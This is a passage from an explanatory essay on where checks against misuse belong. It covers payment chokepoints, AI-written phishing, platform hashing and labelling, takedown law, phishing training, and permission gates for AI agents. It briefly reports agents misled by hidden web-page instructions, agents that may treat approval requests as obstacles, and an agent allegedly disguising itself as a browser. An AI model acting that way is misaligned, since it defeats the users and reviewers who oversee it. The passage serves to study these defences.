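Within a year, companies whose products were being counterfeited began trying something similar. They made a test purchase, traced the payment to the seller's bank and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank or ultimately expel it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) combined data on about 170 such complaints with 429 successful test purchases, made over two years from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 that sold pirated software.

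An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues looked at the next purchase they tried after an account went out of use:

| Result of the next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

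The clearest effect of complaints was to force sellers to change banks, which is expensive because the old bank may keep the money it has held back, in many cases over $1 million. The table is much weaker evidence that complaints ended sales. For pharmacies alone, purchases stopped succeeding slightly less often after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). For software, they stopped succeeding more often after a complaint (38%) than without one (18%), but the 38% is only six accounts out of 16.

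Other evidence suggests that the software trade did collapse. In November 2011 a large software company complained about every program it could find, and then about each new account the programs opened. One program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programs had closed. A Latvian bank that several of them used failed the same month for unrelated reasons, which probably made matters worse.

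The pharmacies survived more often, and McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a larger trade and less thorough enforcement. Sellers began to screen out test buyers by phoning customers or demanding identity documents, but this also drove away real customers. After one program asked new customers for photo ID, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some sellers disguised the type of goods in their payment records, and two programs that sold software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin reportedly failed.

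This kind of chokepoint exists where willing customers pay for something by card. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) found that cutting off payment could also restrict services that knock websites offline for a fee. A thief who sends a false invoice, however, doesn't need a merchant account and can use any bank account, provided the money can be moved on before the victim notices.

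Some phishing operations do have a supplier that is hard to replace. Tycoon2FA rented phishing tools to other criminals, and Microsoft led an operation against its infrastructure in March 2026. By June, phishing linked to the service had fallen 92%, from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million, and no replacement of similar size had emerged. But even the earlier volume was under 1% of the roughly 2.5 billion phishing emails Microsoft now detects each month. Meanwhile, other attackers were leaving email. By the end of June, malicious calls through Microsoft Teams, which mail filters don't normally cover, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

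### AI-written phishing

In April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in a large sample, according to Columbia Engineering, whose researchers worked with the security company Barracuda. They estimated this using software that detects machine-written text, which they calibrated on emails from before the release of ChatGPT. Attackers mainly used AI to improve grammar and spelling and to try out different versions of a message, and their basic strategies had not changed. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not very worried as long as AI spam remained text. The sample consisted of emails that Barracuda had already caught, so it can't show how many got through.

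Better wording weakens the content classifier. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier tests in which filters including Gmail's, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint detected substantially fewer phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that machine-written phishing was closer in vocabulary and context to legitimate mail than older phishing was. But the machine-written samples contained only text, with no record of the sender or server, so the result doesn't apply to the other checks.

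Email filters can check whether the sending server is on the domain's SPF list, whether the message has a valid DKIM signature, whether the address has a suspicious record and whether the account has exceeded its sending limit. Rewriting a message doesn't help it pass these checks, so they work as well against a chatbot's prose as against a person's. However, an attacker with a hijacked account passes most of them.

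SiliconANGLE (2026) reports data from AegisAI, which sells AI-based mail filters, in which both problems appear together. AI-written messages grew from 2.8% of the phishing AegisAI observed in early 2025 to 13.9% by the end of the year, and they reached inboxes at nearly twice the rate of human-written attacks. Almost 73% of those that got through had passed authentication because they came from real accounts that attackers had taken over. The higher rate may therefore be due as much to the stolen accounts as to the writing.

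Links are becoming less useful as evidence too. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes criminal groups that combine generative AI with automated phishing. Their victims enter a code from the attacker on a real Microsoft login page, so a filter that checks where the link leads finds a genuine site.

AI also makes it easier to tailor each message to its recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that language models wrote from people's social media posts with a sample of 6,000 real phishing emails. Other language models, acting as judges, rated 75–92% of the generated emails as personalised, but only 8.6% of the real ones. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the personal details rather than to fluent writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked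 a link in fully automated, personalised emails. The share was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for generic phishing. That experiment had only 101 participants in four groups and did not test filters. If attackers write a different message for every target, receiving servers will find fewer near-identical copies to compare and will have to rely more on the sending account's history and on what the message asks the recipient to do.

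## The case for checking at the platform: matching, removal and labels

A social platform can remove, label or stop recommending a post at any point, because it serves its own copy to every viewer. A mail provider has to judge a message before delivery and can do little once the recipient has acted on it. The platform also knows how many people have seen a post, how many have reported it and what else the account has published. The operator of an image generator normally has none of this information.

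Like mail providers, platforms can also act on harmful content without knowing which tool made it. These advantages matter most when the harm depends on an audience. A fake video of a riot has little effect if hardly anyone sees it, but a faked nude can harm someone even if only one employer or classmate sees it.

### Matching known material

Platforms are best placed to stop material that somebody has already judged. When a moderator confirms that a picture is abusive, the platform computes a hash, a short string of digits that identifies the picture, and adds it to a list. It then hashes each new upload and checks the result against the list before publishing. An ordinary cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture does.

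One simple version is the difference hash. Software shrinks the picture to a grid of nine columns and eight rows and turns it grey. In each row it compares every cell with the one to its right, writing 1 if the left cell is brighter and 0 if it isn't. That gives eight digits per row and 64 in all. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality alters many pixels, but it seldom changes which of two neighbouring areas is brighter. To compare two hashes *x* and *y*, the software counts the positions where they differ:

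*d*(*x*, *y*) = the number of positions *i* at which *xᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ*

If *d* is no higher than a chosen threshold, the software treats the pictures as the same. Suppose the threshold is 8. If the hashes of unrelated pictures behaved like 64 coin tosses, two of them would differ in about 32 places, and the chance of a false match would be about one in 3.6 billion. But a platform comparing a billion uploads with a million listed hashes would still get about 280,000 false matches. Longer hashes largely solve this. Meta's PDQ, which other companies can use freely, has 256 digits and by convention allows up to 31 differences. The hashes of real pictures are more alike than coin tosses would be, so moderators still have to look at some matches.

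Companies can share hashes without sharing the pictures. StopNCII.org, for example, is a service for adults whose intimate pictures others have posted or might post. The person computes the hash on their own device and submits only the hash. Participating platforms can then block the picture even if nobody has posted it there before. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, encourages platforms to send hashes of removed images to such services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

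Matching is no help against a picture that is new, and an image generator can make a new one in seconds.

### Classifiers for new material

To catch new material, a platform trains a classifier on posts that moderators have already judged. The classifier scores each upload, and the platform might remove anything above 0.98, send anything between 0.7 and 0.98 to a moderator and publish the rest. The platform can be stricter with an account that has broken the rules before, or move a post up the moderators' queue as its audience grows.

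Whether a post is harmful and whether AI made it are separate questions, and platforms can train classifiers for either. YouTube introduced an internal system for detecting AI-generated video in May 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found that the share of YouTube uploads with a label rose sharply in the following quarter, and they suggest that the new system may be the reason. Creators can remove a label that rests only on this system's judgement, but not one based on more reliable evidence. This lets honest creators correct the classifier's mistakes, but it also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels.

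### Removal after a report

Matching and classifiers cannot establish whether the person in an intimate picture agreed to its publication. Often the only reliable source is that person, so the platform needs a way to hear from them. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to have one, and covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries" made with AI or other software.

The process starts with a request from the person shown or someone they have authorised. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what a valid request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a short statement that the person believes in good faith it was published without consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

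Platforms had a year to set up this process. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It advises platforms to give each request a number so that people can track it. If the picture is still up after 48 hours, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a complaints site.

The Act suits the limits of what a platform can know, because the platform doesn't have to work out whether the picture is real, and it learns about the lack of consent from the person best able to tell. The duty to remove copies is less clear. Orrick notes that some aspects remain uncertain, and "identical" could be a narrow term. A cryptographic hash would find exact copies but miss a resized one, which is a different file even though a viewer would see the same picture. A platform that uses perceptual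 hashes could remove both. The short deadline may also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures when a report is false.

### Provenance labels need two companies

Some content does harm mainly because viewers don't know that it is artificial. Provenance labels are meant to tell them, but viewers may see no label if the generator's developer doesn't mark the file, or if the platform doesn't read the mark and display a label.

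Many marks are metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its Content Credentials can record the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it. Using them is voluntary, and a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database calls the system "effectively useless" unless platforms adopt it. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed such watermarks by September 2025. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues also found Google's watermark in files from OpenAI and the video company Runway.

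*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms whose policies mention looking for marks that AI generators add to their output, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

### What the audits found

Auditors have tested this arrangement by making images and videos with popular AI tools, posting them and counting the labels. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 items on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

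Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items and found improvement on every platform tested except Instagram. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to three platforms, and only the eight videos among them to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
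|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's results look like a large improvement, but the two audits used different sets of tools, and the second was small and used one new account on each platform.

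Some failures begin with the generator. Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI service, although Meta helps run the C2PA. But in September, 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free tools could read. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files (65%) and failed to label the other 18, even though the generator had marked them.

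It is hard to tell from outside why platforms label some AI content and miss other content. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok missed both the image and the video from OpenAI, although OpenAI's files carried several kinds of mark. YouTube also missed the OpenAI video, although it had labelled all content from OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Indicator found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read the C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

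Platforms also strip marks from the files they host. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could detect. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file with no readable metadata. Only TikTok consistently added its own label to the downloaded file.

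The auditors left the marks in place in these tests, which someone who wants to deceive viewers has no reason to do. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 public posts by other people. They found 400 of these by searching for risky topics such as wars and floods, and identified 43 deepfakes among them, meaning fakes realistic enough to be taken for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. This is a small sample, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. They also cite earlier research in which labels on some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading content that had no label.

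Platforms also rely on creators to label their own posts. Creators had added about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok. On 2 December 2026 Instagram announced that it would stop recommending users who leave realistic AI content unlabelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook is also limiting the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). The penalty gives creators a reason to be honest, but Instagram can apply it only if it detects the AI content itself. The company admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeals process for human-made work that wrongly received an AI label.

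### Deezer and AI-generated music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, labels AI music without relying on a declaration from the creator or generator. It uses a classifier that recognises the output of popular music generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer can extend the classifier to other generators if it has examples of their output, and it reports progress in detecting music from generators the classifier wasn't trained on.

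According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads many tracks, has automated accounts play them and collects the royalties. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

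A check at generation could hardly have caught this fraud, because a song made for fraud can sound just like any other. The evidence is in the listening records, which Deezer has and the music generator doesn't. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated, whether a person or a machine made the music.

Deezer treats AI music itself more mildly, labelling the albums and leaving the tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists without deleting them. It flagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and between the start of that year and August 2026 it took over 42 million out of recommendations (Deezer, 2026). It plans to let listeners exclude AI music from search results before the end of 2026. Wendel writes that removing tracks or cutting off their income would need "careful consideration".

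This restraint makes sense because an AI-generated song is not harmful in itself, and a musician whose work the classifier mistakes for AI loses recommendations but stays in the catalogue. Listeners would struggle to identify AI songs themselves. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% couldn't tell AI music from human music in a test with three songs. However, Deezer is in an unusually strong position, because these fraudsters need it to count their streams and pay them. Someone who spreads a fake war video needs only viewers, and can find them on several platforms.

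### China's labelling rules

The European Union, California and China all legally require some form of marking. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) also lists China among the places that require AI labels on some advertisements. China's general labelling rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They place duties on generators, platforms and app stores.

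Companies that offer AI generation must put a noticeable label on content that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-made and names the provider. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If they find the hidden label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the user has declared the content to be AI-made, they must label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. In each case the platform must also add its own record to the metadata, but most platforms in the September audit did not do so consistently.

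App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check their labelling materials before listing the apps. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and the rules forbid anyone to maliciously remove, forge or hide labels.

The American and Chinese rules address different harms. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the platform removes a picture after a person complains. This works even if the picture came from a model that adds no marks. China's labelling rules don't require a complaint, but they only produce a notice. A notice would help viewers of a fake flood video, which the American law doesn't cover. It would do little for the person in a faked nude, since the picture is still humiliating when labelled "AI-generated".

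China's rules also reduce a weakness that the audits exposed, because a platform that ignores a generator's marks breaks a rule, not just a voluntary promise. App stores are a useful place for a check because there are few of them. But someone who runs an open-weight model on a computer doesn't need an app store and can leave out the marks. The platform then has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection.

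### Copies and private messages

Removal can't undo what happened before it. In the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows, viewers can save a picture and post it elsewhere, and the victim may have to find each copy and send a new request to each platform. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the costs of responding fall first on victims, some of whom can't afford a lawyer. It also notes that a deepfake that spreads in the last days of an election leaves little time to respond. Shared hash lists let platforms block later copies before anyone sees them, but somebody has to identify the picture first.

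Platforms also can't check content they can't read. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers messaging apps but not email or broadband providers, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. On a service with end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the operator's servers can't compare pictures with a hash list or run a classifier on them.

The operator may still know how old an account is and how many messages it sends, which can be enough to limit bulk abuse. It can also act when a recipient reports a message and includes a readable copy. But members of a group that trades abusive pictures don't want to report them, and closing the group doesn't delete the copies on their phones.

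## The case for checking at the point of use

On an end-to-end encrypted service, any check on a message's content has to run on the participants' devices. Network engineers have a broader argument for putting checks at the ends, which applies even when the network can read everything it carries.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which jobs a communication network should do and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program on A reads the file from a disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program on B writes it to another disk. The first disk may return wrong data, software may make a copying mistake, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash during the transfer.

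A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats. A better method is to store the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. After the transfer, B reads the copy back from its own disk, recalculates the number and sends it to A. If it differs from the stored checksum, the program copies the file again. This final check catches damage from any of the steps, so the program needs it however good the network is.

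Saltzer and colleagues conclude that reliability checks inside the network are justified only to improve performance. The improvement can be large. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives intact on about 37% of attempts, but a file of 1,000 packets arrives intact only about once in 23,000 attempts. Some repair along the route makes long transfers practical, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

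Checks along the route can also give people false confidence. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a group of linked networks verified packets on each hop from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files, whose owners had to compare them with old listings by hand.

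The accountant's phone call to the supplier is a final check of this kind. Mail filters block most fake emails, but she still needs to call because the filters can't verify whether the supplier has really changed banks.

However, the file transfer has a much better final check than most people can provide. A good checksum almost never misses damage, and a failed transfer can be repeated. People miss many fakes, and a bank may be unable to recover the money. Where the last check is weak and mistakes are hard to reverse, earlier checks do more than improve performance. Saltzer and colleagues recognised a similar difference in speech. A recorded message needs to be more accurate than a live call because the listener can't ask the speaker to repeat a word.

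### When one end is the attacker

The file-transfer example also assumes that both ends want the transfer to succeed. Saltzer and colleagues did briefly consider an end that could not be trusted. They generally wanted programs to handle their own encryption, but accepted that a network might also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking information.

Clark and Blumenthal (2011) address this problem in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*. People accept email from strangers they don't trust, and a server along the route is often a better place for a spam filter or virus checker than the recipient's computer. The server can compare mail sent to many people and stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable machine. Clark and Blumenthal therefore propose a "trust-to-trust" argument, in which a job belongs wherever users can trust someone to do it properly.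 On this view, the accountant's mail provider is part of her end of the connection if her firm chose it and trusts it.

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) apply the original end-to-end argument to AI agents by asking whether the endpoint can do the whole job. An agent can't reliably prevent its own leaks, because an attacker who manipulates its reasoning also manipulates the check, so they would put the control outside the agent. The end-to-end argument supports a check by the person or service that would be harmed, but gives no reason to rely on the sender.

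### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, base their argument on the information that a model lacks. A phishing email that mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment could use exactly the same words as an honest email. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link. The model that writes the email has access to neither, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

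A request to an AI system can look harmless even when the user plans to cause harm. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, and would still have to obtain materials and grow the organism.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be "downstream", where attackers use a model's output. They use the word broadly, since the email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses they recommend against phishing often work in distribution, before a message reaches its reader. These tools can also lack the context to judge a message, as with the generic opening messages that Microsoft found in business email compromise.

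In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included sexual images of adults made without their consent, but changed this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nudes, because this hinders legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. They also see value in reviewing account histories on hosted models.

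Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it. He considers blanket statements that rule out either kind unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard work on models as useless. They are persuasive about ordinary email, where the model lacks the decisive facts. O'Keefe's position fits weapons better, because there may be no later check that anyone can count on. Narayanan and Kapoor played down the risk from weapons in 2024, arguing that the information was already on the internet. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back new models until its misuse classifiers improve reflects a different judgement about what models can now add to that information.

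In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor again place the main defences against misuse downstream and urge governments to make society more resilient. Rescorla, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), also wants policy to focus on downstream effects, but mainly because sophisticated users can run capable open models without safeguards.

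Narayanan and Kapoor admit that moving the defences downstream imposes "a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone has to learn new ways to judge what is real now that any picture may be artificial. They think developers should bear some of this burden, but say that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

Organisations that use AI would have to do much of this work. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that they need their own safety experts, as in other risky industries. Guidance from American bank regulators in 2011 made each bank responsible for the risks of the models it used, including those built by vendors. Hospitals monitor medical devices because the manufacturer can't see the patients. But aircraft and medical devices also have to meet safety standards before anyone uses them, so these examples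 support checks before and during use more than they support leaving safety to the user. The essay also cites figures suggesting that banks are not ready: 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some capacity, but fewer than 12% describe their governance of AI as well defined and resourced.

### Warnings and scanning on the device

A phone can analyse a call as it happens, or a message after decrypting it. Google began offering Scam Detection for calls on its Pixel phones in late 2024. A model checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a caller who claims to be from a bank and asks for an urgent transfer, and warns the owner during the call. The model runs on the phone, so Google doesn't need to receive the conversation. But the owner has to turn the feature on and can ignore the warning.

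Scanning is more controversial when it can lead to a report about the device's owner. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of hashes of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would be able to review the matching photos and report the account. Privacy advocates and security researchers objected, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

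Supporters of on-device scanning see it as a way to find known abuse images without giving a company's servers access to everyone's private files. Opponents answer that the same software could search for anything on its list of targets, including political material, and that phone owners can't inspect the list. A government could demand additions to it. Determined offenders could switch to software that doesn't scan, while everyone else's phones would still be scanned. A list of hashes would also miss newly generated images, and Rescorla describes the detection of AI-made abuse images as imperfect.

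The trust-to-trust argument helps explain why people object to one device check and accept another. Clark and Blumenthal discuss "trusted systems", hardware that would stop people from using music and films in ways copyright holders disallow, and ask "trusted by whom?" A scam warning serves the phone's owner, whereas a scanner that reports the owner serves someone else. Apple's Communication Safety feature falls between the two. It blurs nude images on a child's device and shows a warning, but sends no report to Apple.

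### Banks, shops and DNA suppliers

Many harmful plans need a company to carry out the last step, and the company can refuse. When an accountant enters new bank details from an email that claims to be from a supplier, her bank may compare the supplier's name with the name on the receiving account. Large British banks introduced this check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer one since October 2025. If the names don't match, the accountant sees a warning, however convincing the email was. But she can still make the payment, and a fraudster may have opened an account under a similar name.

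Banks and shops also receive requests from AI agents. An order may look the same whether the customer wanted it or hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer digitally signs a "mandate" that records what the agent may buy, and the shop and payment companies can compare the order with it. If the customer authorised running shoes for up to $120 and the agent orders gift cards, the mandate doesn't cover the purchase. But a customer can sign a mandate that is too broad.

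Tran and colleagues draw on an older network design with a similar principle. In that design, a sender first had to get the receiver's permission, and equipment along the route discarded traffic that lacked it. Tran and colleagues propose giving an agent permission for a particular destination, type of data and purpose, and letting a trusted authority revoke it.

A website can also refuse agents altogether if it can recognise them. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the company's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. A site's refusal may thus serve its commercial interests as well as its customers' safety.

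DNA suppliers can provide a late check against biological weapons. Someone who obtains a dangerous design from a model still has to make it, and may need to order synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins. If they find a match, a specialist examines the order and may ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The supplier has the ordered sequence and a delivery address, which the model's operator may lack.

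AI can weaken this check too. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening software often missed. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team ran these tests on computers and didn't make the toxins. But better software doesn't help if a buyer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

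### Training people to recognise phishing

The last check is often a person, so many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. In 2023 the organisation sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, while a fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one.

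The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently people had done their annual security training and how likely they were to click.

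A small improvement helps little when an attacker needs only one victim. Suppose 50 employees receive the same email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the figure is still 98.7%.

The effect was weak partly because employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful people, although Ho and colleagues found no similar benefit among those who finished a static page. Each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

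*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training had no significant effect on whether 12,511 employees of a financial technology company clicked on or reported simulated phishing emails. Before the test, some employees watched video lectures, some watched lectures and then did interactive exercises, and some had no training. The untrained group was small, which makes a modest benefit harder to detect. Across all groups, 7% of people clicked on the emails that were easy to spot and 15% on the hard ones.

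Training may even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training pages could make people more susceptible to phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in older records of 19,341 university employees and 17 fake-email campaigns. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

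The width of that range shows how much the estimate depends on the statistical method. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the records can't separate the click's influence from the page's. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people may grow bolder when a click has no bad consequences. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed the effect.

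*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. But the rate can also fall because the emails are easier to spot, and in San Diego the choice of email alone could change the click rate by 29 percentage points. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of these programmes a "hotly-debated topic". The comparisons with untrained employees in San Diego and at the financial technology company suggest that employers should expect little from the usual training.

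Employees are more useful when they report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the workload was manageable, and that people kept reporting over long periods. Rozema and Davis found that in 36–55% of their campaigns, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. In those cases, a security team has a chance to remove the email from other inboxes before it does any damage.

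The San Diego researchers recommended that employers concentrate on technical measures, according to the trade publication HR Dive. These include two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct domain. If an employee follows a link to a site whose address is one letter off, the password manager won't fill in the password. This doesn't protect against the attacks that Axios described, in which victims enter the attacker's code on a real Microsoft page. It also doesn't help the accountant, who can pay the false invoice without giving anyone her password.

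## Checking each agent action before it runs

People in the phishing trials had to judge one email at a time. Many AI agents put their users in a similar position by asking for approval before running a command. A person, a classifier or a second agent that can look things up can make the decision at such a permission gate, usually after fixed rules have handled the easy cases.

A gate can compare the command with the request that led to it and stop the action before it does damage, whereas the file server receives only the command. The comparison matters because the same command can be right in one session and wrong in another. Deleting a branch of code, for example, is fine if the user named that branch.

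*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a separate reviewer, rather than the agent, should decide whether an action runs. Developers train the agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to make that decision, and engineers can test and improve the reviewer without changing the agent.

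### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

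People who have to approve dozens of routine commands stop reading them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues add that some users don't understand what a command will do, even when they read it carefully. Some people also switch the prompts off because of the interruptions.

People may be more useful watching the work as a whole than approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. An interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action, so it doesn't replace a check before the action runs.

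### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approval decisions. The company made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

The software first checks each action against a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read a file or search for text. Actions that use these tools run immediately, and so do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, for example one for a program that formats code. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

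Auto mode also lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a classifier check. This keeps routine programming fast, and Anthropic reasons that people can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), requests to websites, changes to files outside the project and the launching of further agents. The classifier is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It works in two stages:

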